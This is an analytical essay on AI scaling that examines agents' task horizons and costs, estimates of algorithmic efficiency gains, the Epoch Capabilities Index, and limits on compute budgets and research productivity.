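These numbers don't fit the step formula. If failures occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling its length would square the chance of success, so October's 46 percent would fall to 21 percent, but it fell only to 35 percent. The kind of work probably explains much of the difference, since some long tasks are easy for agents and some short ones are too hard. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

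The same pattern helps explain some much lower estimates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculated that AI agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. ECI-based extrapolations of METR's trend give lengths 33 and 41 times as great.

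Whether agents are improving at real work as fast as on the benchmark depends on the success rate chosen. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at that fairly low success rate, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months. At 80 percent, Naam found much slower growth than forecast. His figure is more relevant to people who need reliable work. The longer task lengths measured at lower success rates are more useful to someone who can easily check an agent's work and discard the failures.

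### What long tasks cost

If systems complete longer tasks only by using far more compute, the horizon could keep growing even when the longest tasks are no longer worth the money. Ord examined this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50 percent horizon, divided by the hours a person would need to complete that task.

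METR published a graph of time horizon against spending for several models. The line for people is nearly straight, because eight hours of an engineer's time cost about eight times as much as one hour. Every model's curve flattens as spending rises. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, nearly three times as much as a human engineer, and still failed half the time.

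Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, even at each model's cheapest point on the curve. Ord regards this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend. However, his sample was small, and METR's prices for some OpenAI models were estimates that may have been too high.

One reply is that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. A contributor to *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* doubted that value rises only in proportion to length, as it would if employers paid by the hour. If an agent can work for only an hour, somebody has to divide up the job, check each piece and fit the pieces together. An agent that can do the whole job saves that person's time as well.

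Newer models can also be cheaper. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The cost of a given piece of work can therefore fall quickly, but Ord asked about the longest tasks a new model can manage, and the tasks in a fixed test don't get longer as models improve. The best performance is still expensive. On a coding test, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra for about a fifth of the cost.

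Reliability can matter more than price. *Agent economics a BOTEC on feasibility*, a back-of-the-envelope model, treats an agent's horizon as a half-life, so its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by that amount. Suppose the half-life is two hours, and each attempt costs $1 per hour that the task would take a person. If the agent has to start again after every failure, a two-hour task takes two attempts on average, a four-hour task takes four and a 20-hour task takes 1,024. Compared with a person who charges $120 an hour and always succeeds, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 14 hours. Cutting its price to a tenth raises that limit to about 20 hours, while doubling its half-life at the original price raises it to about 28.

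The limit disappears if someone can check the work along the way, as in the earlier example of a ten-step proof. With a reliable check every two hours, each stage takes two attempts on average. If the checks themselves take no effort, the total effort rises only in proportion to the length of the task.

### When a small edge decides the outcome

Competition can turn small differences in ability into large differences in results. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern compares the chess player Magnus Carlsen, at his record rating of 2882, with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. Komodo's lead of 476 Elo points gives it an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−476/400)), or 94 percent, per game. Gwern calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

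The arithmetic is right if no game is drawn. Carlsen would have to win at least three of the five games, each with a probability of 6 percent. The chances of exactly three, four and five wins are about 0.191, 0.006 and 0.0001 percent, which add up to just under 0.2 percent. But an expected score counts a draw as half a win, so a score of 94 percent doesn't necessarily mean a 94 percent chance of winning each game. If Komodo won 88 percent of games and drew the rest, its score would still be 94 percent. It would then never lose a match, and would draw one only if all five games were drawn, about once in 40,000 matches.

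A small advantage in each game becomes a large one over a long match. A player who wins 55 percent of games, with no draws, wins 59 percent of five-game matches, 84 percent of 101-game matches and 99.9 percent of 1,001-game matches.

Business can work the same way. Gwern gives the example of a shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent. If the margin is 3 percent, a better route planner that cuts total costs by 1.5 percent raises profit by about half. Investors who earn one percentage point more than their rivals every year also pull further ahead as the returns compound.

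These examples explain why a company might pay a great deal for a slightly better model, but they are less informative about the benefit to everyone else. A horse that wins by a fraction of a second takes the prize, but its speed doesn't make the prize any larger. If every shipping company buys the same route planner, competition may lead them to pass most of the savings on to customers, and the gain to society is the 1.5 percent cut in costs.

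### Where more intelligence stops helping

Felten made the opposing case in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, using a simple model in which a system makes many separate decisions and each right answer is worth more than a wrong one. In the model, people make errors at a constant rate, while the machine's error rate falls exponentially. The machine adds nothing until it is as accurate as people. Its value then rises sharply and soon levels off, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

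For example, suppose people are wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the machine's error rate halves every year after it matches theirs. In the first year, its share of right answers rises from 95 to 97.5 percent, which is half of the possible improvement over people. After three years, it has made seven eighths of that improvement.

Felten's model and the step formula give such different results because they describe different kinds of work. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent gives nine more correct answers in every thousand separate decisions. On a 500-step task where a single mistake means failure, the same cut raises the chance of success from under 1 percent to 61 percent. Sorting photographs is closer to the first case, and writing a large program is closer to the second. Felten acknowledged that doing one task better might also make other tasks easier. A reader of his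 post added that a sudden improvement in nearly all tasks at once might be enough to change human life forever.

Even a system that made no mistakes would be limited by factors other than its intelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed several in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which discusses what he called the marginal returns to intelligence. They are the speed of experiments and machinery, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits that people are slow to change, and the laws of physics. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those years go on trials that cannot be hurried. Making all the other work instantaneous would still leave six years. Amodei nevertheless expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, partly because intelligence can find ways around some of these limits, such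 as designing better experiments.

Current models are already capable enough for many everyday jobs. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic's strongest public model is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. He recommends the stronger model for long, difficult or complex tasks.

The leading models still fall short on demanding work in ways that benchmark scores don't show. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Graders scored the results by hand, giving Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas in research tasks, settle for their first attempt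 and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to rely on them to check each other's mistakes.

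## How fast better algorithms lower the cost of a capability

Better algorithms let developers train a model of the same ability with less compute. Researchers can measure the saving directly when an old result takes little compute to repeat. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI trained a series of image-recognition networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. The most efficient 2019 design needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) gives the pace as one doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold growth a year.

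Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a leading language model with old methods to measure how much worse it would be. Most estimates of algorithmic progress in language models are therefore residuals, meaning the part of an improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of extra compute. Economists measure technical progress similarly, by calculating how much an economy should have grown from its extra workers and machines and crediting the rest to technology.

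### The gain that compute does not explain

Efficiency gains are easy to calculate when two models score the same. If a 2023 model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a 2025 model reached the same score with 10^24, efficiency rose ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. Usually, though, the newer model used more compute and also scored higher, so the researcher has to know how much the old methods would have gained from the extra compute.

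Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of this rate in 2024. They collected over 200 test results from language models released between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training text could contribute more in later years. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year, the figure Ord uses.

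When algorithmic progress is measured as a residual, it includes everything the researcher left out. Better training data counts as algorithmic progress, and so does any mistake about how much compute a company used. Longer reasoning, like that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, also counts, because the calculation includes only training compute.

### One scale from many tests

As the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed, loss doesn't measure what developers gain by training models further after pretraining. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) have almost the same pretraining loss, IT之家 reports, but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

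Benchmarks do register such gains, but each one is useful for only a few years. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on the hardest mathematics tests of 2025, and the leading models of 2025 would all get nearly full marks on the tests of 2020. The index gets around this by fitting many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

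score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models whose scores link their tests, as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

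The resulting scale sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch's public index uses the same approach with larger numbers, and Barry (2026) has since given it better-justified uncertainty estimates in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

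One number can't describe a model completely. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. But the method is useful for measuring returns to compute because the fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any regular relation between capability and compute comes from the test scores.

### A line that moves up each year

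Ho and colleagues found that capability rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They write this as

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the slope and b is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms raise b, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope. This model therefore builds in the logarithmic returns that Ord complains about.

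Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from models that differed in compute but not in method. They used Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, each of which contains several sizes of model trained in the same way. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, roughly the difference between the original GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

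With the slope fixed, the rest of each model's capability is b. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year's gain could let a developer reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the compute, a reduction by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168). Or the developer could use the same compute and gain about 0.3 units of capability a year, over half of the total rate of progress. Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts METR's time horizons fairly well. By their conversion, a gain of 0.3 units makes the time horizon about three times as long.

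The estimated gain in efficiency from better algorithms depends heavily on the slope, as a comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 shows. GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units better and, by Ord's figure, used ten times the compute. With a slope of 0.168, compute accounts for 0.39 of those units and better algorithms for the other 0.10, which is a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency over about two years. The gain falls to 1.2-fold with the slope of the Llama 2 models alone (0.20) and rises to 5.9-fold with that of the Llama 3.1 models (0.12).

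Because of this kind of uncertainty, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1-fold to 50-fold around their central estimate of 6-fold progress a year. They trust the Llama 3.1 slope least because it implies about 20-fold progress a year, much more than earlier studies found, and they could not explain the difference. A separate estimate, based on the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable, gave 9-fold progress a year, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

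### How a ceiling makes progress look flat

Shukla (2025) was much more pessimistic that same month in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*. He estimated that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and concluded that scale alone is no longer a path to human-level AI.

The flattening comes from Shukla's choice of curve. He assumed an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 95 percent, so gains must shrink as scores approach that ceiling. He fixed the curve's position using two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. In his figures, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute falls from 12 points at 10^25 FLOP to three at 10^26 and less than one beyond 10^27.

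The formula behind the capabilities index produces the same effect even when capability rises steadily. Suppose five models are equally spaced, and each step up multiplies the odds of a right answer by four. The table shows their scores on an easy test and on one three steps harder.

| Model | Easy test | Gain | Hard test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | | 1.5% | |
| 2 | 80% | 30 points | 6% | 4 points |
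| 3 | 94% | 14 points | 20% | 14 points |
| 4 | 98.5% | 4 points | 50% | 30 points |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1 point | 80% | 30 points |

Whether progress appears to be stalling or accelerating depends on whether one looks at the easy test or the hard one. Faulty questions limit scores further. About 6.5 percent of the questions on the original MMLU contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. That gain of less than four points removed more than half of the mistakes that a model could still correct.

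Shukla's two reference points are also unreliable. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took over 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the figure he used. His figure for Claude is an outside estimate, since Anthropic had not published one. The two models also come from different companies and years, so a curve drawn through both includes any gains from better algorithms in the apparent effect of compute.

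His result matters to customers who need only what MMLU-Pro tests, because they have little left to gain from a bigger model. But it isn't evidence of how fast abilities the exam doesn't test are improving. The index avoids this problem only as long as researchers keep adding harder tests, and the difficulty of the newest tests is uncertain because few models have done well on them.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

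Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss. They credit algorithmic progress with a 700-fold reduction from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training time can also fall because programmers keep the chips busier, so the 700-fold figure doesn't purely reflect a reduction in the number of operations.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain in efficiency per year |
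|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Compute to match AlexNet on images | 1.7 times |
| Ho's 2024 study, 2012–2023 | Compute to reach a given loss on text | About 3 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2019–2026 | Training time to match GPT-2's loss | About 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | Training compute to reach a given capability | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
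| Ho and colleagues (2025), best algorithms | Training compute to reach a given capability | 9 times (range 3 to 40) |

Capability-based estimates are higher than loss-based ones, partly because they include gains from reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that algorithmic progress sped up between 2024 and 2025, especially since the ranges overlap.

Progress in capabilities themselves has probably sped up since then. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

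In a logarithmic model, doubling the pace of capability gains means squaring the yearly growth in effective compute. If effective compute had been growing 24-fold a year, from fourfold growth in physical compute and sixfold in efficiency, it would now have to grow 576-fold. With physical compute still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to improve 144-fold a year. More likely, the slope relating capability to the logarithm of effective compute has changed. Ho and colleagues measured it on the Llama models, whose developers used nothing like the reinforcement learning of 2026, and the newer kinds of training may produce more capability from the same compute.

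### Falling prices

Algorithmic progress reaches customers as falling prices. According to the *AI Index 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford University cited by Lu, the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite two broader measurements of the price of a fixed benchmark score. In one, prices fell five- to tenfold a year. In the other, they fell an average of 13-fold a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science.

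Prices fall faster than algorithms improve. The compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold each year as chips improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate, from models that anyone can download and run, that the efficiency of running a model roughly triples each year. Together these account for a 4.5-fold yearly fall in price. The rest of the fall, a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9, would have to come from sources such as lower profit margins and better use of each chip when it serves many customers at once.

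A cheap model may also get its ability from an expensive one. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large model's answers, a method called distillation, and the small model's price need not reflect the cost of training the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of training efficiency for this reason. Falling prices are therefore good evidence that an ability soon becomes cheap once one developer has achieved it, but weaker evidence about the cost of achieving it first.

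### Anthropic's training runs

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess at it, although it is one of the two numbers that every residual depends on. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, some of which were the best available at the time. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. He also wrote that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress.

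The logarithmic model supports Kaplan. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so a model trained with less than 10^26 used at most five times as much. With a slope of 0.168, five times the compute adds 0.27 units of capability. GPT-5 was already 1.05 units above GPT-4 in the summer of 2025, and the best models of 2026 are stronger still. Extra training compute can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the improvement in the models Kaplan describes. The rest includes the effects of better data and longer reasoning, as well as better algorithms in the narrow sense.

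Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said that day that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Kaplan and McCandlish were the first two names on OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which persuaded much of the industry to build bigger models, so neither has a history of underrating compute.

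Their figures still come from a single company. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. OpenAI attributes more of its progress to compute. The pretraining loss of its models fell steeply in 2026, to about 0.76 for a model that began producing major mathematical results, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. Mowshowitz points out that the loss had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from training after pretraining and from reasoning. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company measured loss.

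Compute can still matter when a released model's training run is small, because the total for that model leaves out the experiments that led to it. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and McCandlish warns that such a threshold can miss highly capable models. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although McCandlish expects it to affect his own company more than most.

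### How much progress fixed hardware allows

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. With one step defined as the capability gained from a tenfold increase in effective compute, a threefold gain in efficiency is worth 0.48 of a step (log₁₀ 3), and a sixfold gain is worth 0.78. Physical compute that grows fourfold a year adds another 0.60 of a step each year.

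| Efficiency gain per year | Steps per year on fixed hardware | Steps per year if compute also grows fourfold | Share of the pace left if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 1.08 | 44% |
| 6 times | 0.78 | 1.38 | 56% |
| 9 times | 0.95 | 1.56 | 61% |
| 50 times | 1.70 | 2.30 | 74% |

On fixed hardware, a full step would take about 25 months if efficiency tripled every year and 15 months if it rose sixfold. If training compute stopped growing, progress would therefore slow by roughly half, by the central estimates. The rows for no gain and for a 50-fold gain are the ends of the range that Ho and colleagues give, which is so wide that the data exclude very little. The table also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute, which is the most doubtful part of the calculation.

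### Ord's objection about constants

Ord raises a more basic objection in his essay for Forethought. A year of algorithmic progress divides the computation needed for every level of ability by about three, but that computation still grows exponentially from one level to the next. Computer scientists still consider an exponential-time algorithm inefficient after its constant factor has been reduced.

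He is right about any single moment. A company that wants to be one step ahead of today's best model must pay ten times as much, however good the algorithms have become. But the comparison with computer science works only for an improvement that happens once. If the cost of level n is now 10^n and efficiency grows by a factor of g every year, then after t years the cost is

10^n / g^t.

Suppose each step up in capability costs ten times as much as the last, and better algorithms divide the cost of any given level by g every year. A developer with a fixed budget can then advance by log₁₀ g steps a year for as long as the gains continue. Progress is linear because the exponential fall in cost over time offsets the exponential rise in cost with capability. Ten years of threefold annual gains divide the cost by 59,049, which is enough for 4.8 steps. Hardware has worked the same way for decades,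 since Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, only lowered the cost of every level by the same factor.

Lu makes this argument for pretraining loss. If efficiency doubles d times a year and the yearly budget of electricity stays fixed, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks after t years to a fraction

(1 + (2^(dt) − 1) / (d ln 2))^(−κ)

of its starting value, where κ is the exponent of the scaling law. Lu uses κ = 0.063. At the AlexNet rate of 0.75 doublings a year, this part of the loss falls by 31 percent in ten years. Without any gains in efficiency it falls by 14 percent, because the developer can still add each year's compute to the last. Lu concludes that repeated doublings are a requirement for continued scaling. The formula also shows how slow progress can be even when they arrive on time.

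Better algorithms can sustain steady progress in capability on their own only if the yearly gains in efficiency don't shrink and the computation needed for each level rises no faster than exponentially. If efficiency triples in the first year and each later year's gain is the square root of the one before, the total gain never exceeds ninefold, which is less than the tenfold gain needed for one step. If the first step needs ten times as much computation, the second a further hundred times and the third a further thousand, ten years of threefold gains cover only two full steps, instead of the four they would cover if every step needed ten times as much. Whether the gains shrink depends largely on how fast research effort has to grow to sustain them.

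### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Ho and colleagues made that assumption because they had too little data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested it experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that it does not hold for the most important innovation.

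A 2024 estimate found that algorithmic efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, researchers removed innovations one at a time from small modern language models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other papers that untested ones added less than another tenfold. The total is therefore under 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year in the 2024 estimate.

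Gundlach and colleagues then trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models; a "retro" transformer without the main improvements made since 2017; and an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The modern transformer's advantage over the retro one changed little with scale, but its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute because the transformer's loss falls with a better exponent. By extending these curves to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

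This conflicts with the view, which Genewein and colleagues repeat, that the gains came mostly from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. It also partly answers Ord's argument, since an algorithm with a better exponent changes the shape of the cost curve as well as its constant factor, though researchers have found few such algorithms.

Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between model size and text is another innovation whose value grows with scale. Suppose that his rule and OpenAI's older one recommend the same model at some small budget, and that limited size and limited text contribute equally to the loss there. Suppose also that both contributions fall with an exponent of 0.35, close to the corrected Chinchilla values. At 1,000 times that budget, Hoffmann's rule takes between a third and a half of the compute that the older rule takes to reach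 the same loss. At a million times the budget, it takes between a thirtieth and a twentieth.

If compute grows fourfold a year, the budget takes about five years to rise from 1,000 to a million times the starting point. Over that time the measured gain from Hoffmann's rule increases roughly tenfold, or 1.6-fold a year, without any new discovery. Part of measured algorithmic progress may therefore be a delayed benefit of growing budgets, and that part would end when budgets stopped growing. A halt could also make new discoveries harder, because an idea that helps only in very large training runs would show no benefit in small ones.

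If progress on fixed hardware were only 1.5-fold a year, each year would add 0.18 of a step, and a full step would take more than five years. That rate is probably too pessimistic, because companies whose compute stopped growing would still have today's enormous clusters and could keep finding methods that work at that scale. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has also fallen about 2.5-fold a year, which suggests that progress at a small, fixed scale can be fairly quick when people compete for it.

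Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that innovations of this kind weaken the case for AI progress that accelerates without more hardware. He argues that the size of this effect depends on how companies measure their gains. Comparing today's methods with an LSTM includes every benefit that came from greater scale. Davidson guesses that companies instead measure their progress every few months. Compute usually grows only about 1.4-fold in three months, so very little of the gain measured over that time can come from greater scale. He concludes that the effect is small, but this rests on his guess about how companies work, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

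### The record of older algorithms

Computer scientists were improving algorithms long before anyone trained language models, and progress has varied widely from one kind of problem to another. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used textbooks and more than a thousand research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all. For large problems, 43 percent had improved at least as fast as computer hardware, and 14 percent had improved vastly faster.

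Better algorithms have greatly sped up linear programming. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000, so the algorithms alone made the solution a little over twice as fast each year on average. By contrast, sorting by comparison has had little room to improve since 1945, when John von Neumann's merge sort came close to the minimum of about n log n steps for n items.

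The value of an improvement to a classical algorithm often depends on scale too. An algorithm that takes n log n steps instead of n^2 needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. Replacing the LSTM also helped more at larger scales, and the classical example makes that pattern seem less like a peculiarity of neural networks. But an algorithm can be well ahead on paper and still have no practical use, as was the case with the fast matrix multiplication that OpenAI's models found.

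This history is a reason to doubt that the computation needed for every AI ability will fall at the average rate. Efficiency could keep improving for abilities such as programming while hardly changing for others, and an index that averages over many tests would hide the difference. Sorting also shows that algorithms can reach a limit beyond which they can't improve. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for learning from text, and Ord takes the human mind as a sign that much more improvement is possible, since people become generally intelligent without reading an entire internet. A child hears something like 100 million words by the early teens, while DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 14,000 times as many tokens. The child's brain has an advantage, however, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped how it learns.

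## Whether spending and research effort can outrun rising difficulty

Rising costs slow progress only if budgets don't keep up, and so far AI budgets have. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, investment in AI hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computation per dollar grew 1.5-fold. Together, these account for the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs. The leading companies have also doubled or tripled their staff every year.

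### How long budgets can keep growing

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs a little higher, at about fivefold a year. It gives figures of 125-fold and 3,000-fold for how much further compute could grow by 2030, equivalent to about three and five years of growth at that rate. According to the analyses it cites, chip factories and power supplies could support such growth until about 2030, but forecasts after that are much less certain.

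The world's total AI computing power is growing more slowly than the computing power used per training run, at about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate used by Cunningham and colleagues. If both rates continued and a training run used 2 percent of the world's AI chips, its successor nine years later would need all of them.

Money for larger training runs would also run out on a similar timescale. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If the $500 million cost grows 2.5-fold a year, a run will cost about $49 billion after five years. Companies could afford that, since Meta has announced plans to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure and OpenAI $500 billion. After twelve years, a run would cost $30 trillion, about the annual output of the US economy.

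That calculation assumes chips keep getting cheaper. If they stopped, spending would have to grow fourfold a year to sustain the same growth in compute, and the cost would reach $30 trillion in eight years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that the transistors in the best circuits are about ten atoms wide, and that most forecasters think Moore's law will end this decade or has already ended.

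Investors may stop funding AI long before the economy is unable to support more spending. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investment still funds most of their spending, and many customers have yet to see a benefit. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Technical gains also don't always pay for themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved as much as the scaling laws predicted.

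Local opposition is another constraint. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion.

The OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030 range from a standstill to AI that matches people at any job they can do remotely. As a precedent for a standstill, the OECD cites passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. In the standstill scenario, AI in 2030 can do many tasks that take people hours, but not reliably. METR's tests suggest that the best public models had already reached that level by November 2026, so progress would have to stop about now for the scenario to hold.

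### Ideas that get harder to find

Larger budgets also pay for more research, but each discovery may take more work than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effort that went into improving it. They estimated that effort as research spending divided by researchers' wages.

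Their best-known example is the semiconductor. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. Thorstad reports that research productivity fell 18-fold over the same period. Since the pace of improvement hardly changed, the industry's research effort must have grown about 18-fold.

Other fields show the same pattern. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields were growing 15 percent more slowly. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes Bloom's estimate that research productivity in the economy as a whole halves every 13 years.

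These figures show that ideas are getting harder to find, but research can still have a high return, which economists measure as the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. In semiconductors, effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 6.7 percent a year, while transistor counts doubled every two years, or about 35 percent a year (both continuously compounded). The return was therefore about 5. For the whole economy, if effort has to double every 13 years, or grow by 5.3 percent a year, to keep productivity growing at 1.5 percent a year, the return is only about 0.3.

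When both growth rates are steady, this return equals the ratio λ/β from the growth law for research. A technology that does its own research accelerates only if that ratio is above one. Such a technology would therefore accelerate if it behaved like semiconductors, despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity.

### Estimates for software and AI

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe four ways to estimate the return. The simplest, dividing one growth rate by the other as above, gives only a rough answer. A regression on the logarithms of the data is more accurate if the record is long enough. The other two treat progress as partly random. One finds the parameters that make the observed record most likely. The other also considers which values were plausible beforehand, which helps when data are scarce.

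They applied these methods to American productivity, computer chess and several other kinds of software. The record of the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 illustrates why they allowed for randomness. Its efficiency rose gradually with small fluctuations, then jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

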